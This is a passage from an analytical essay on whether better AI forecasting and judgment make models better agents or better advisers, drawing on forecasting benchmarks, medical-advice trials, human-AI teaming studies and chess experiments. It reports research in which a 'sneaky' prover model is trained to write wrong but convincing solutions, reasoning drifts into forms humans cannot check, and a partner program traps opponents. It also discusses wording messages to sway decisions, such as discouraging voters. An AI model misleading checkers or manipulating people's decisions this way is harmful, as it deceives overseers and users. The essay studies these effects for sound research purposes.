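Some of what these models learn transfers to other tasks. OpenForecaster, the 8-billion-parameter model from the open-ended training, was also better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on two tests of academic reasoning, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. A program could use this calibration to make the model say "I do not know" whenever its confidence is low. *FutureOmni* (2026) reports a similar effect for video and sound. Models that learned to predict what comes next also improved at working out when events in a recording take place, more than models that had learned to describe recordings.

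But all of these are tests of answering questions. Nobody seems to have trained a model on resolved questions and then measured whether it improved at agent tasks such as fixing software or shopping online. So the central empirical claim of the fungibility argument, that a better forecaster is a better agent, has not been tested directly in the case that matters most for current proposals.

### Forecasting and research

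The closest thing to such a test involves research, a limited kind of agent task. For AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues trained one copy of an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, with OpenForecaster's method, which supplies the model with articles. They then gave this copy tools to search for news itself. It made 8.3 calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, so training in judging evidence seems to have reduced how much the model searched for it. Its forecasts improved on one benchmark and got worse on another, though neither change was large compared with the statistical uncertainty.

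AlphaBet trains search and forecasting together, and both improved. To measure each gain separately, the researchers collected the articles the model found before and after training, then asked several models to forecast from each collection. The articles found after training improved every model's score, including those of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only by 0.011 to 0.016 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Given the same articles, AlphaBet's forecasts beat the untrained model's by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from reading the evidence better, and the smaller gain from finding better evidence came from training that also rewarded the search.

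Their experiments also include a case where the models' probabilities got worse but their choices didn't. Many developers divide each answer's reward by the spread of rewards among answers to the same question. This is harmless for many purposes, but in forecasting it made the models' probabilities too extreme. The outcome they rated most likely was still right about as often as before, so neither the damage nor its repair would have much affected a program that simply picks that outcome. But a program that compares the probability with a threshold, like the one that books backup suppliers, could have made worse decisions.

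There is clearer evidence of transfer in the other direction, from agent skills to judgment. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from March to May 2026 and found that research tools improved the forecasts of all 12. With tools, the average score (lower is better) improved from 0.670 early in an event's life to 0.606 near its end, as more news came out, while without tools it stayed flat. Better research agents make better forecasters, so even a company that only wants to sell forecasts has a reason to improve its agents.

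Work on coding shows how transfer could be tested directly. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks and testing it on six outside benchmarks before and after. The model improved on all six, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points, including on coding projects that take several hours, a length the training tasks didn't cover. But this was transfer from coding to coding, and the training tasks had rewarded the changes seen in the model's behaviour. Researchers could similarly test a model on agent tasks before and after training it to forecast.

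### How good AI forecasters are

AI forecasters now do about as well as the best people. On Metaculus questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In spring 2025, the gap was 20 points.

All 12 models in Forecast-Dojo did worse than the prices on the prediction market Polymarket. The best model scored 0.546, compared with the market's 0.498 (lower is better). The models could read only archived news, whereas traders could use anything they knew.

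Because these systems are already this good at forecasting, even partial transfer to agent tasks could matter. For the same reason, further gains in forecasting may be small, and small gains would help agents less.

### What correlations between skills can show

Models that are more capable in general tend to forecast better. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested several models on 1,499 questions about real events. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better), compared with 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.179 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro worked from research that GPT-5 had collected, so its lead over GPT-5 came from better judgment of the evidence. Bosse and colleagues call forecasting a robust measure of general intelligence.

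Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a general dimension in models' benchmark results and a second one. Models that score high on the second, notably Anthropic's Claude models, are better at agentic tasks than their general ability would suggest and comparatively weak at vision and mathematics. Skill as an agent therefore seems to be partly separate from general ability, which makes the fungibility argument look weaker than it would if a single ability lay behind every score.

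Forecasting may also be partly separate from general ability. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-run civilizations trade, form alliances and fight. The models' overall scores followed their real-world forecasting rankings more closely than they followed an index of general ability.

The same benchmark tests forecasting what will happen separately from predicting the effect of an action. The researchers saved a game, changed one thing, such as the money in a civilization's treasury, and played on from both versions. Models that were good at forecasting the ordinary course of the game weren't consistently good at predicting what the change would do. Most predicted the direction of the effect better than chance but badly misjudged its size. In the standard setting, nine of the eleven would have been more accurate if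 they had predicted no effect. The models also revised their forecasts as much after irrelevant changes as after real ones. Agents and advisers both need to predict the effects of actions, so these results are a reason to doubt that training on resolved news questions is enough for either.

Even a very high correlation between forecasting and agent skill wouldn't show that training one improves the other. Suppose, in an invented example, that each model's forecasting skill is F = G + f and its agent skill is A = G + t, where G is general ability and f and t are independent special skills. If G has a variance of 9 among models, and f and t each have a variance of 1, the correlation between F and A is

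9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

Making a model larger and training it on more data raises G, which improves both skills, but training it on resolved questions might raise only f, which would leave its agent skill unchanged. The correlation would be 0.9 in either case.

Forecasts can also improve without any change in the model. Bosse and colleagues improved their system's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 by having it split each question into smaller ones. An agent would get this benefit only if someone built the same procedure into its scaffold.

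To find out which kind of improvement forecasting training brings, developers would have to train copies of one model differently and compare them on agent tasks. One copy could learn from resolved questions with their true outcomes, and another from the same questions with the outcomes shuffled, as in the PaW experiment. If only the first copy became a better agent, the improvement would come from what it had learned about the world. If both improved equally, the extra practice in reasoning would be the more likely explanation. If neither improved, a developer could train this part of judgment without making agents much better, at least until someone connected an agent to the forecaster.

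## Whether the most accurate judge gives the best advice

Better judgment in a model may also do little for the people it advises. They have to describe their problem, understand the answer and decide whether to trust it, and any of these steps can go wrong even if the model can work out what they should do. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing a model's answers with those of people who consult it on the same questions.

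### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Each person read one or two of ten short scenarios describing the symptoms of conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia or a common cold without naming them. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the control group used whatever sources they liked, mostly search engines and health websites.

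When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming conditions.

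Part of the loss came from what users told the models. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that the user's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them, though in seven of those the user supplied more later. Small differences in wording also changed the models' responses. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

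The rest of the loss came afterwards, when people named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. A typical conversation contained about two suggestions, and 34% of all the suggestions were right. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were right, so their choices among the suggestions were hardly better than chance.

These two losses affect the fungibility argument differently, because only the second is specific to advising. An agent that booked appointments for patients would also depend on what they told it, so incomplete descriptions would hurt its performance too. But it wouldn't have to get its conclusion across to anyone before acting.

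An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company has retired the model in the study and that its current models are much better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Better models could choose the right level of care more often, which the models in the study often got wrong by themselves. But those models already named conditions correctly about 95% of the time, so any large improvement there has to come from the conversation with the user.

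### What users gain from a stronger model

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b on 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. The models first answered the questions alone, and then several hundred paid participants answered them with help from one of the models. Alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. People using GPT-4o were more accurate than people using Llama by 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and by 5 points if they first tried the question themselves.

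GPT-4o lost accuracy mainly because users asked it something different from the test question. In one test question, a number is 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred, and the user has to pick which of four options could not be that number. If the user leaves out the options, the question has no single answer. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user passes on the question more or less exactly, the model answers, and the user submits that answer.

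Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o had answered the question correctly all 50 times it was tested alone. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user didn't submit it. In the rest, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer or no clear answer.

Users also caught some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's, which narrowed the difference further. Users were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions with Llama and 15% with GPT-4o.

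Users still benefited from the model's help. Those who had tried a question first corrected 54% of their wrong answers with it and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Replacing the weaker model with the stronger one raised the model's own accuracy by 25 points, but its users' accuracy by only 5 to 9. This supports the view that advising is a separate skill. It doesn't support the hope that better judgment will help people more than agents, because a program that submitted the model's answers directly would have gained the full 25 points.

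The measured gap depends partly on how researchers test the model alone. When Chang and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, the models' solo accuracy differed from their users' accuracy by 21 points on average, compared with 10 points when the models could answer freely. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), GPT-5.2 passed a medical triage test in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write normally. Bean and colleagues also used multiple choice for the level of care, so they may have underestimated how well the models could do alone.

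### When a less accurate adviser is more useful

The most accurate system may not be the right one to give people. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers someone who can either accept a system's recommendation or solve the case without it. This person ignores the system in cases where it is unreliable, so extra accuracy in those cases doesn't help. It would be better to trade some of it for more accuracy in the cases where the person accepts the recommendation.

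As a made-up example, suppose half of a doctor's cases are easy for the system and half are hard. The doctor can tell which are which and, working alone, gets 85% of each kind right.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | System acting alone | Doctor accepts easy cases and solves hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 70% | 80% | 87.5% |
| System B | 98% | 58% | 78% | 91.5% |

System A would suit a hospital that wanted to automate every decision, but system B would be better for helping doctors. Improving B until it matched A would therefore make it a better agent but a worse adviser. The 2020 study trained models on real datasets to maximise the expected combined results of the person and the system, and found that this could work better than training for accuracy alone.

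A less accurate system can be the better adviser only while people are better than the system at something. Once both systems are more accurate than the doctor on hard cases too, the doctor should accept every recommendation, and the system that is more accurate overall is again the better adviser.

An adviser can also become more useful without becoming more accurate. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested image classifiers that identify features a person can recognise, then use them to choose a label. People who saw only the label classified images no better than people without help. People who could also inspect the features did better, mainly because they rejected more of the model's wrong labels. When the model was wrong, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the label.

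### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored lower than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 times the typical spread of scores (Hedges' g, which includes a correction for small samples). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

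Most of that AI was not generative, so the three researchers repeated the analysis for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). On a test where scores had a spread of 10 points, AI would raise a person's score by about 5 points on average, but the two together would still score 3.5 points below the better of them alone.

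The best predictor of how much people gained from the AI was whether it was better than they were alone. They gained a lot when it was, but not when it was weaker. This is the main evidence against treating advice as a skill wholly separate from judgment. A more accurate judge tends to give more useful advice, even though people waste part of it. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, although the experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways.

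### Whether the gap is shrinking

Results for advised people look much better in several newer experiments than in the one by Bean and colleagues. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin diseases. Each physician answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a system built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the same cases, so the physicians would have scored higher by always copying it.

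The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. Their decisions depended heavily on the citations. When a physician thought at least one citation supported the right answer, they adopted it 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. But citations could also make wrong answers convincing. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, 92% of physicians kept their own answer if the citations didn't seem to support CORA's, but only 35% did if the citations seemed to support it. That last comparison is based on only 48 decisions.

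*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. People alone got 28.4% right. When they could see the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, they got 38.3%, slightly more than the model's own 37.7%. The test included only 122 questions, so the difference is less than one question. People improved mainly where the model's suggestions were right, and did not improve significantly where the suggestions were wrong.

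One way to compare these studies is to ask what share of the possible gain people received, that is

(people with adviser − people alone) / (adviser alone − people alone).

A share of 100% means that advised people did as well as the adviser, and a negative share means that the advice made them do worse.

| | People alone | Adviser alone | People with adviser | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
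| Bean and colleagues, naming a condition | Above 34.5% | 94.9% | Below 34.5% | Negative |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 71% |
| Xu and colleagues, low-confidence questions | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% | 106% |

The share rises down the table, but this may not be because the models are newer. Bean and colleagues tested members of the public, who had to describe the problem to the model themselves. In the other two experiments, the model received the question directly and people only had to judge its answer, which removes the first of the two losses.

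Other results with trained users vary. In the trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with access to a model named the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, and students without one in 32.4%. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a model that diagnosed well on its own did not significantly improve the reasoning of 50 physicians, according to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024).

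Good results in an experiment may also not lead to better outcomes for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, in which treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the AI but was also compatible with no effect. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the AI had little room to improve outcomes.

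The average shortfall against the better party shows no sign of shrinking. It was 0.23 in the 2024 analysis and 0.35 in the 2026 one, and the margins of error overlap. Without outlying experiments, the 2026 figure drops to 0.20. Peer-reviewed experiments also test much older models than people now use, and nobody seems to have repeated the study by Bean and colleagues with the best models of late 2026.

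The gap between an adviser's accuracy and its users' accuracy can be misleading. If the adviser improves from 80% to 95% and its users improve from 75% to 85%, the gap doubles from 5 points to 10, but the users are better off. The fungibility argument depends on how much users gain for each point the adviser gains, which is two-thirds of a point in this invented example. Of these studies, only ChatBench allows a rough estimate of that figure, between a fifth and about a third of a point, and it compares two models that are now old.

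### Skilled people as advisers and teachers

Among people, too, someone can be better than others at a task without giving better advice on it. *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes four studies in which Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) found that the best performers gave more advice than others, but their advice was no more helpful. The British Psychological Society notes that players in one of the tasks, a word game called Word Scramble, had little time to absorb the advice, and that a long list of good suggestions might have helped them more over a longer period. Levari and colleagues warn against concluding that an adviser's performance never matters.

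If the same holds for AI, training that makes a model more knowledgeable might mostly make its answers longer. But the studies concern simple tasks with short-term results. They provide little evidence about decisions such as whether to evacuate an embassy, where the adviser's forecast may be most of what the official needs.

Tests of AI tutors show a similar split. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) tested models on solving mathematics problems and on tutoring students. To grade the tutoring, they trained a separate model to tell expert teachers' replies from novices'. Models that solved problems well were not necessarily good teachers. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that leading models did well on tasks with checkable answers but had trouble applying principles of teaching, such as setting a suitable challenge. The models they fine-tuned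 on teaching material improved substantially.

Both benchmarks grade what the tutor writes, not what a pupil learns from it, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments with advised people. Their most useful result is that training on teaching improved teaching, which suggests that developers can work on this skill directly.

### Whether a good judge would foresee how people respond

The obvious reply is that a good enough judge needs no separate skill, because how a person will respond to advice is one more thing to forecast. Suppose an adviser can word its advice in several ways. If the person makes decision d with probability P(d | m) after reading message m, and U(d) is the expected utility of that decision for the person, the adviser should choose the message with the highest

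Σ P(d | m) · U(d).

Suppose someone has symptoms of a blood clot in the lung and should go to hospital. In this invented example, 40% of such people would go if given a list of five possible conditions with their probabilities, and 80% would go if given a plain instruction with one reason. Both messages are based on the same medical judgment, but an adviser that can predict these rates will choose the instruction.

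This is right about an ideal judge, but the models in these experiments were poor at predicting what people would do. Bean and colleagues repeated their study with GPT-4o playing the patients, told to act as someone without medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real ones. Their performance on each scenario was also unrelated to how well real people had done on it.

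Chang and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the users in their study, and it greatly overestimated how often they would get the right answer. Across questions, the correlation between simulated and real accuracy was about 0.4. After they fine-tuned the simulator on real conversations about 237 of the questions, the correlation on the remaining questions rose to about 0.64. A model can therefore learn to predict its users' mistakes, but this one needed records of people using chatbots, which training on resolved news questions doesn't provide.

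An adviser also has to use what it foresees. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of a health app to five versions of a Gemini-based chatbot that differed only in their instructions. One version let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four had to ask follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis, and their diagnoses were about 28% more accurate on average. The model could already interview users well, but did so only when instructed to. The study didn't measure what users decided, so it shows how to reduce the first loss in the study by Bean and colleagues but not the second.

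The best recent models have improved at this without such instructions. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models passed 88% of tests of sharing and seeking information, while models with downloadable weights passed 30%. The study suggests that the difference comes from how developers train the models. More reasoning, which usually improves a model's judgment, made models more likely to take the initiative but also more likely to give in when a teammate pressured them. If an adviser drops a correct recommendation because the user objects, its good judgment doesn't help the user.

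A fairly simple experiment could show whether the reply is correct. Developers would improve a model's judgment in stages, without training it on conversations with people, and have similar groups of users consult each version about the same problems. The model would also forecast what each user would decide. If the forecasts improved from version to version and the users' accuracy rose along with the model's own, better judgment would be enough to produce better advice. If the users' accuracy instead levelled off until developers trained the model on real conversations, advising would be a separate skill.

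But if the reply is correct, advisers are more like agents, because an adviser that chooses its words for their effect on someone's decision is planning, with the person as the environment it acts on. A political campaign's program could use the same ability to find the wording most likely to discourage an opponent's supporters from voting. LawZero's Scientist AI would only predict how a patient would respond to each message, so someone else would have to choose the message and decide which effects are good.

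## Which skills are needed only for advising a person

Good advice takes more than accurate judgment, but the additional skills may be useful to agents too. One way to sort them is to ask of each skill who needs it. There are three possible answers:

- Any decision-maker needs it, including an agent that answers to nobody.
- Anything that serves a person needs it, including an agent acting on instructions.
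- Only an adviser needs it, because its user remains the one who decides.

Suppose a traveller asks an AI system about hotels. Whether the system books the room itself or leaves the choice to the traveller, it has to estimate how likely each hotel is to be noisy and know that this traveller sleeps badly. Explaining why the more expensive hotel is worth the money is necessary only if the traveller makes the choice. If some skills are useful only for advising, developers can improve them without making agents better.

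### Calibration, values and missing information

Calibration is useful to any decision-maker, including both the factory's manager and its ordering program.

Learning what a person values is useful to anything that serves that person. Language models often guess what a user wants when they could ask. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) attribute this to training that rewards each reply by itself, which gives little reward to a question because it doesn't solve anything yet. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that also depends on later turns. After each candidate reply, a second model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply gets a higher reward if those turns bring the user closer to the goal, give the user less to read and hold the user's interest.

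In one test, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model also made the text lowercase and deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model first asked how to split the text and how to handle errors. When 201 people wrote documents with one of the assistants, the training raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

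The training also made the model ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%.

An agent that wrote the function and then ran it would have needed the same answers from the user. An agent may even need to know more about a person's values than an adviser does. At the factory, an unneeded backup costs 10 and the risk of a supply failure is 6%, so booking a backup is worthwhile only if an uncovered failure would cost more than about 157. An adviser can tell the manager this without knowing what a failure would cost, but an agent deciding whether to place the order has to know or guess that cost.

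Noticing missing information is also useful beyond advice. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a leading cardiologist who realises that a junior colleague knows more about a patient's history, and asks him. She needs this skill because she is making the decision. Sometimes only the user has the missing information, and then advisers and agents both have to ask for it. Yamin and colleagues trained models to notice a missing cost, a skill that an agent about to place an order needs even more than an adviser does.

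### Reasons that a person can check

An agent that works alone does not need reasoning that anyone else can follow. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark while planning in an algebraic shorthand it invented.

Training a model only for right answers can make its reasoning harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. They were reliable at the start of the model's training but became slower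 and less accurate as it continued.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model to write solutions that are easy to check. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the prover, is told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earns a reward when the verifier rates its solution as likely to be correct, provided the solution is in fact correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. The verifier then trains on solutions from earlier rounds, including the misleading ones, and the process repeats.

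By the end of training, people could check the model's helpful solutions as easily as its solutions from before training, and it solved substantially more problems than before. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

Developers may be able to make a model's solutions easier to check without losing accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the problem-solving model unchanged and trains a second one to translate its solutions into a more checkable form. The translated solutions were more legible and no less accurate, though nobody has yet measured the improvement with human readers. If the result holds up, giving checkable reasons is a separate skill that developers can add after the first model has made its judgment.

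People may be unable to check an AI's explanation even when they can read it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people answered questions. Some received AI recommendations and explanations but couldn't discuss them with the AI. On every question where the AI was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. In a different experiment, people who could talk to a chatbot improved even on questions that it couldn't answer alone. The experiments also used different questions and AI systems, so conversation may not explain all of the difference.

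These results suggest that an adviser needs checkable reasons, unlike an agent working alone. But many agents don't work alone. An agent that needs a supervisor's approval has to justify its plan, and an agent applying for a loan has to give reasons the bank can verify.

### Hunches that nobody can explain

An experienced firefighter may sense that a building is dangerous without knowing why. As the comparison with AlphaGo suggested, an agent can act on a sound hunch like this, but a person being advised also needs reasons.

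For this reason, *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* prefers a "Peter Singer AI", which reasons in checkable steps, to a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights are hard to verify. Asking the "Dalai Lama AI" for its reasons might not help, because people often make up reasons for their intuitions afterwards, and an AI might do the same.

Johnson and colleagues expect wiser AI to be easier to understand. They say wisdom includes rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and the ability to manage them, which means recognising one's own ignorance, looking for other perspectives and choosing between rules that conflict. An adviser that lowers its confidence because it has recognised a gap in its knowledge can report that gap. However, Johnson and colleagues accept that the reasons people give may be stories inferred after the fact. They think such stories are often wrong but can still be useful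 as justifications.

This dispute is partly about what to call wisdom. The rest depends on whether a user needs to know how the adviser really reached its conclusion, and often the user doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explaining how a model reasoned from showing that its answer is right. If a model guesses the answer to a mathematics problem and then finds a proof, the proof still shows that the answer is right. No comparable proof exists for a model's hunch that a business partner will break a contract. A plausible explanation made up afterwards could mislead the user, because it would sound just as convincing if the hunch were wrong.

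A user can also accept a hunch because of the adviser's record. If similar hunches have been right 80% of the time, the user has good reason to take the next one seriously, even without an explanation. There is no such record for rare decisions, such as whether to evacuate an embassy. An agent's developer has no record in those cases either, but the agent doesn't have to convince anyone before it acts.

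Wise intuition is more useful to agents than to advisers for the decisions that are hardest to check. Work that makes an AI's reasoning easier to check helps advisers more than agents, unless it also makes the reasoning more accurate.

### Advice that the person can carry out

The best decision can be bad advice if the person is likely to follow only part of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model uptake as θ, the share of recommendations that the person follows. The person's actual behaviour is then a mixture,

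π_actual = θ · π_advice + (1 − θ) · π_habit,

where each π is a rule for choosing actions. The adviser should choose the recommendations that make the mixture work best, which may differ from those that would work best if the person followed them all.

In an invented example, a course of tablets cures 90% of patients who finish it and 30% of those who stop early, while a single injection cures 75%. The tablets are the better treatment for a patient who always follows instructions. But if only half of patients finish the course, the tablets cure 60%, and a doctor should recommend the injection. The doctor should recommend the tablets only if more than 75% of patients finish them.

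People in business often overrule the advice they get. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by about 6%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that if an adviser assumes a person will follow a plan exactly, even rare departures from it can make the results arbitrarily bad.

This skill is not unique to advisers. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that finding the best recommendations reduces to an ordinary planning problem, in which the person's habits are part of how the world behaves. A good planner can therefore solve it once someone supplies the habits. One of their examples is a program that tells workers in Alibaba's warehouses which box to use, which is at least as much directing them as advising them. Workers often chose a different box, so other researchers changed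 the recommendations for the orders where this was most likely. Workers then overruled the program 19% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

### Chess partners that help and trick

Chess provides a clearer test of whether a strong player is automatically a good partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) formed teams of one strong chess program and one weak one. The strong program was usually Leela, which plays far better than any person. The weak one was a version of Maia that imitates human players who are better than only about 20% of those on a chess website. Before each move, a coin toss decided which program played it, and the two couldn't consult each other. A brilliant move could be a bad choice if the weak program then had to follow it up.

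Hamade and colleagues built three programs to replace Leela as the strong partner. One considers who might play the next two moves, uses Maia to predict what the weak players would do, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. Its team scored 66.5% against a team of Leela and the same weak partner, where 50% would be an even match. In ordinary chess against Leela, the program scored only 14%. All three programs beat Leela as partners, both in this game and in another where the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses the move.

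The researchers measured how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning. The new program's moves lowered it by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's, so the new program was playing slightly worse. But its weak partner's moves lowered it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the weak player on Leela's team.

Part of that second difference came from setting traps. The new program's moves made the opposing weak player's next move 1.38 points worse, an effect that Leela's moves didn't have. The program used the same predictions of a weak player's mistakes to help its partner and to trap its opponent. This is good evidence that partnering is a different skill from playing well. It is also evidence that the skill has hostile uses. However, the study tested the method only with programs, not with human players.

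### Correcting and teaching a particular person

To correct someone's mistakes, an adviser has to know which mistakes that person makes. In the chess experiments, programs designed for Maia lost when paired with a weakened version of a different chess engine, which played at Maia's level but made different mistakes. Hamade and colleagues had more success with imitations of 23 individual human players. A program with information only about how people of roughly the same strength play was a better partner than Leela for 18 of them, although typically by a small margin. General knowledge of human errors therefore helps, though less than knowledge of the individual.

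An adviser can also teach the person to make better decisions. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to teach four grandmasters some of what AlphaZero had learned. The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to chess plans, and kept those that contained something missing from human games. They then chose positions that illustrated each plan.

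Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions, then saw AlphaZero's choice in each one and the continuation it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same plans. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Positions in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
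| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the last one's gain amounts to a single position. The new positions may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters' comments make real learning more plausible. One called an idea that went against normal chess principles "clever" and explained why it worked. Others sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something more familiar.

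AlphaZero could beat any grandmaster but had no way to teach its chess concepts, so Schut and colleagues had to build a separate method for that. Teaching is therefore a good candidate for a skill that only advisers need, since an agent acting alone has no reason to improve anyone else's play. But before involving the grandmasters, the researchers tried to teach each concept to another AI program and dropped those it couldn't learn. Developers could use the same method to pass knowledge from one agent to another.

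### Partners that are not people

Agents increasingly have to work with weaker partners of their own. A company might have an expensive model plan a project and leave most of the steps to cheaper ones, which must be able to follow the plan.

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to write solutions that a weaker model could continue. The stronger model had learned a special notation for arithmetic that the weaker one didn't use. The two wrote each solution together, with a coin toss deciding which wrote each new word, and the stronger model learned only from solutions that ended correctly. Within 20 updates, its use of the notation fell from 99% to 0%, while it remained more accurate than its partner.

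Jiao and colleagues applied the method to harder mathematics. They trained one model with tandem training and another alone, then had each alternate reasoning steps with the original, untrained model. The model with tandem training kept 99.8% of its solo score, and the other kept 94.3%. Both did about equally well alone, so in this case learning to work well with a partner did not reduce solo performance.

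These researchers hope the method will help people follow what AI is doing, but they tested it only on pairs of models. West and colleagues also recommend it for communication between AI agents. For now, the evidence that the method would make an AI better at managing other agents is stronger than the evidence that it would make an AI better at advising people.

### Modelling a listener

Several of these skills depend on working out what someone else knows and intends, an ability psychologists call *theory of mind*. Riedl and Weidmann studied its role in conversations with AI, using data on 667 people from the ChatBench experiment. They had language models rate how much each person's messages took account of what the chatbot knew and could do.

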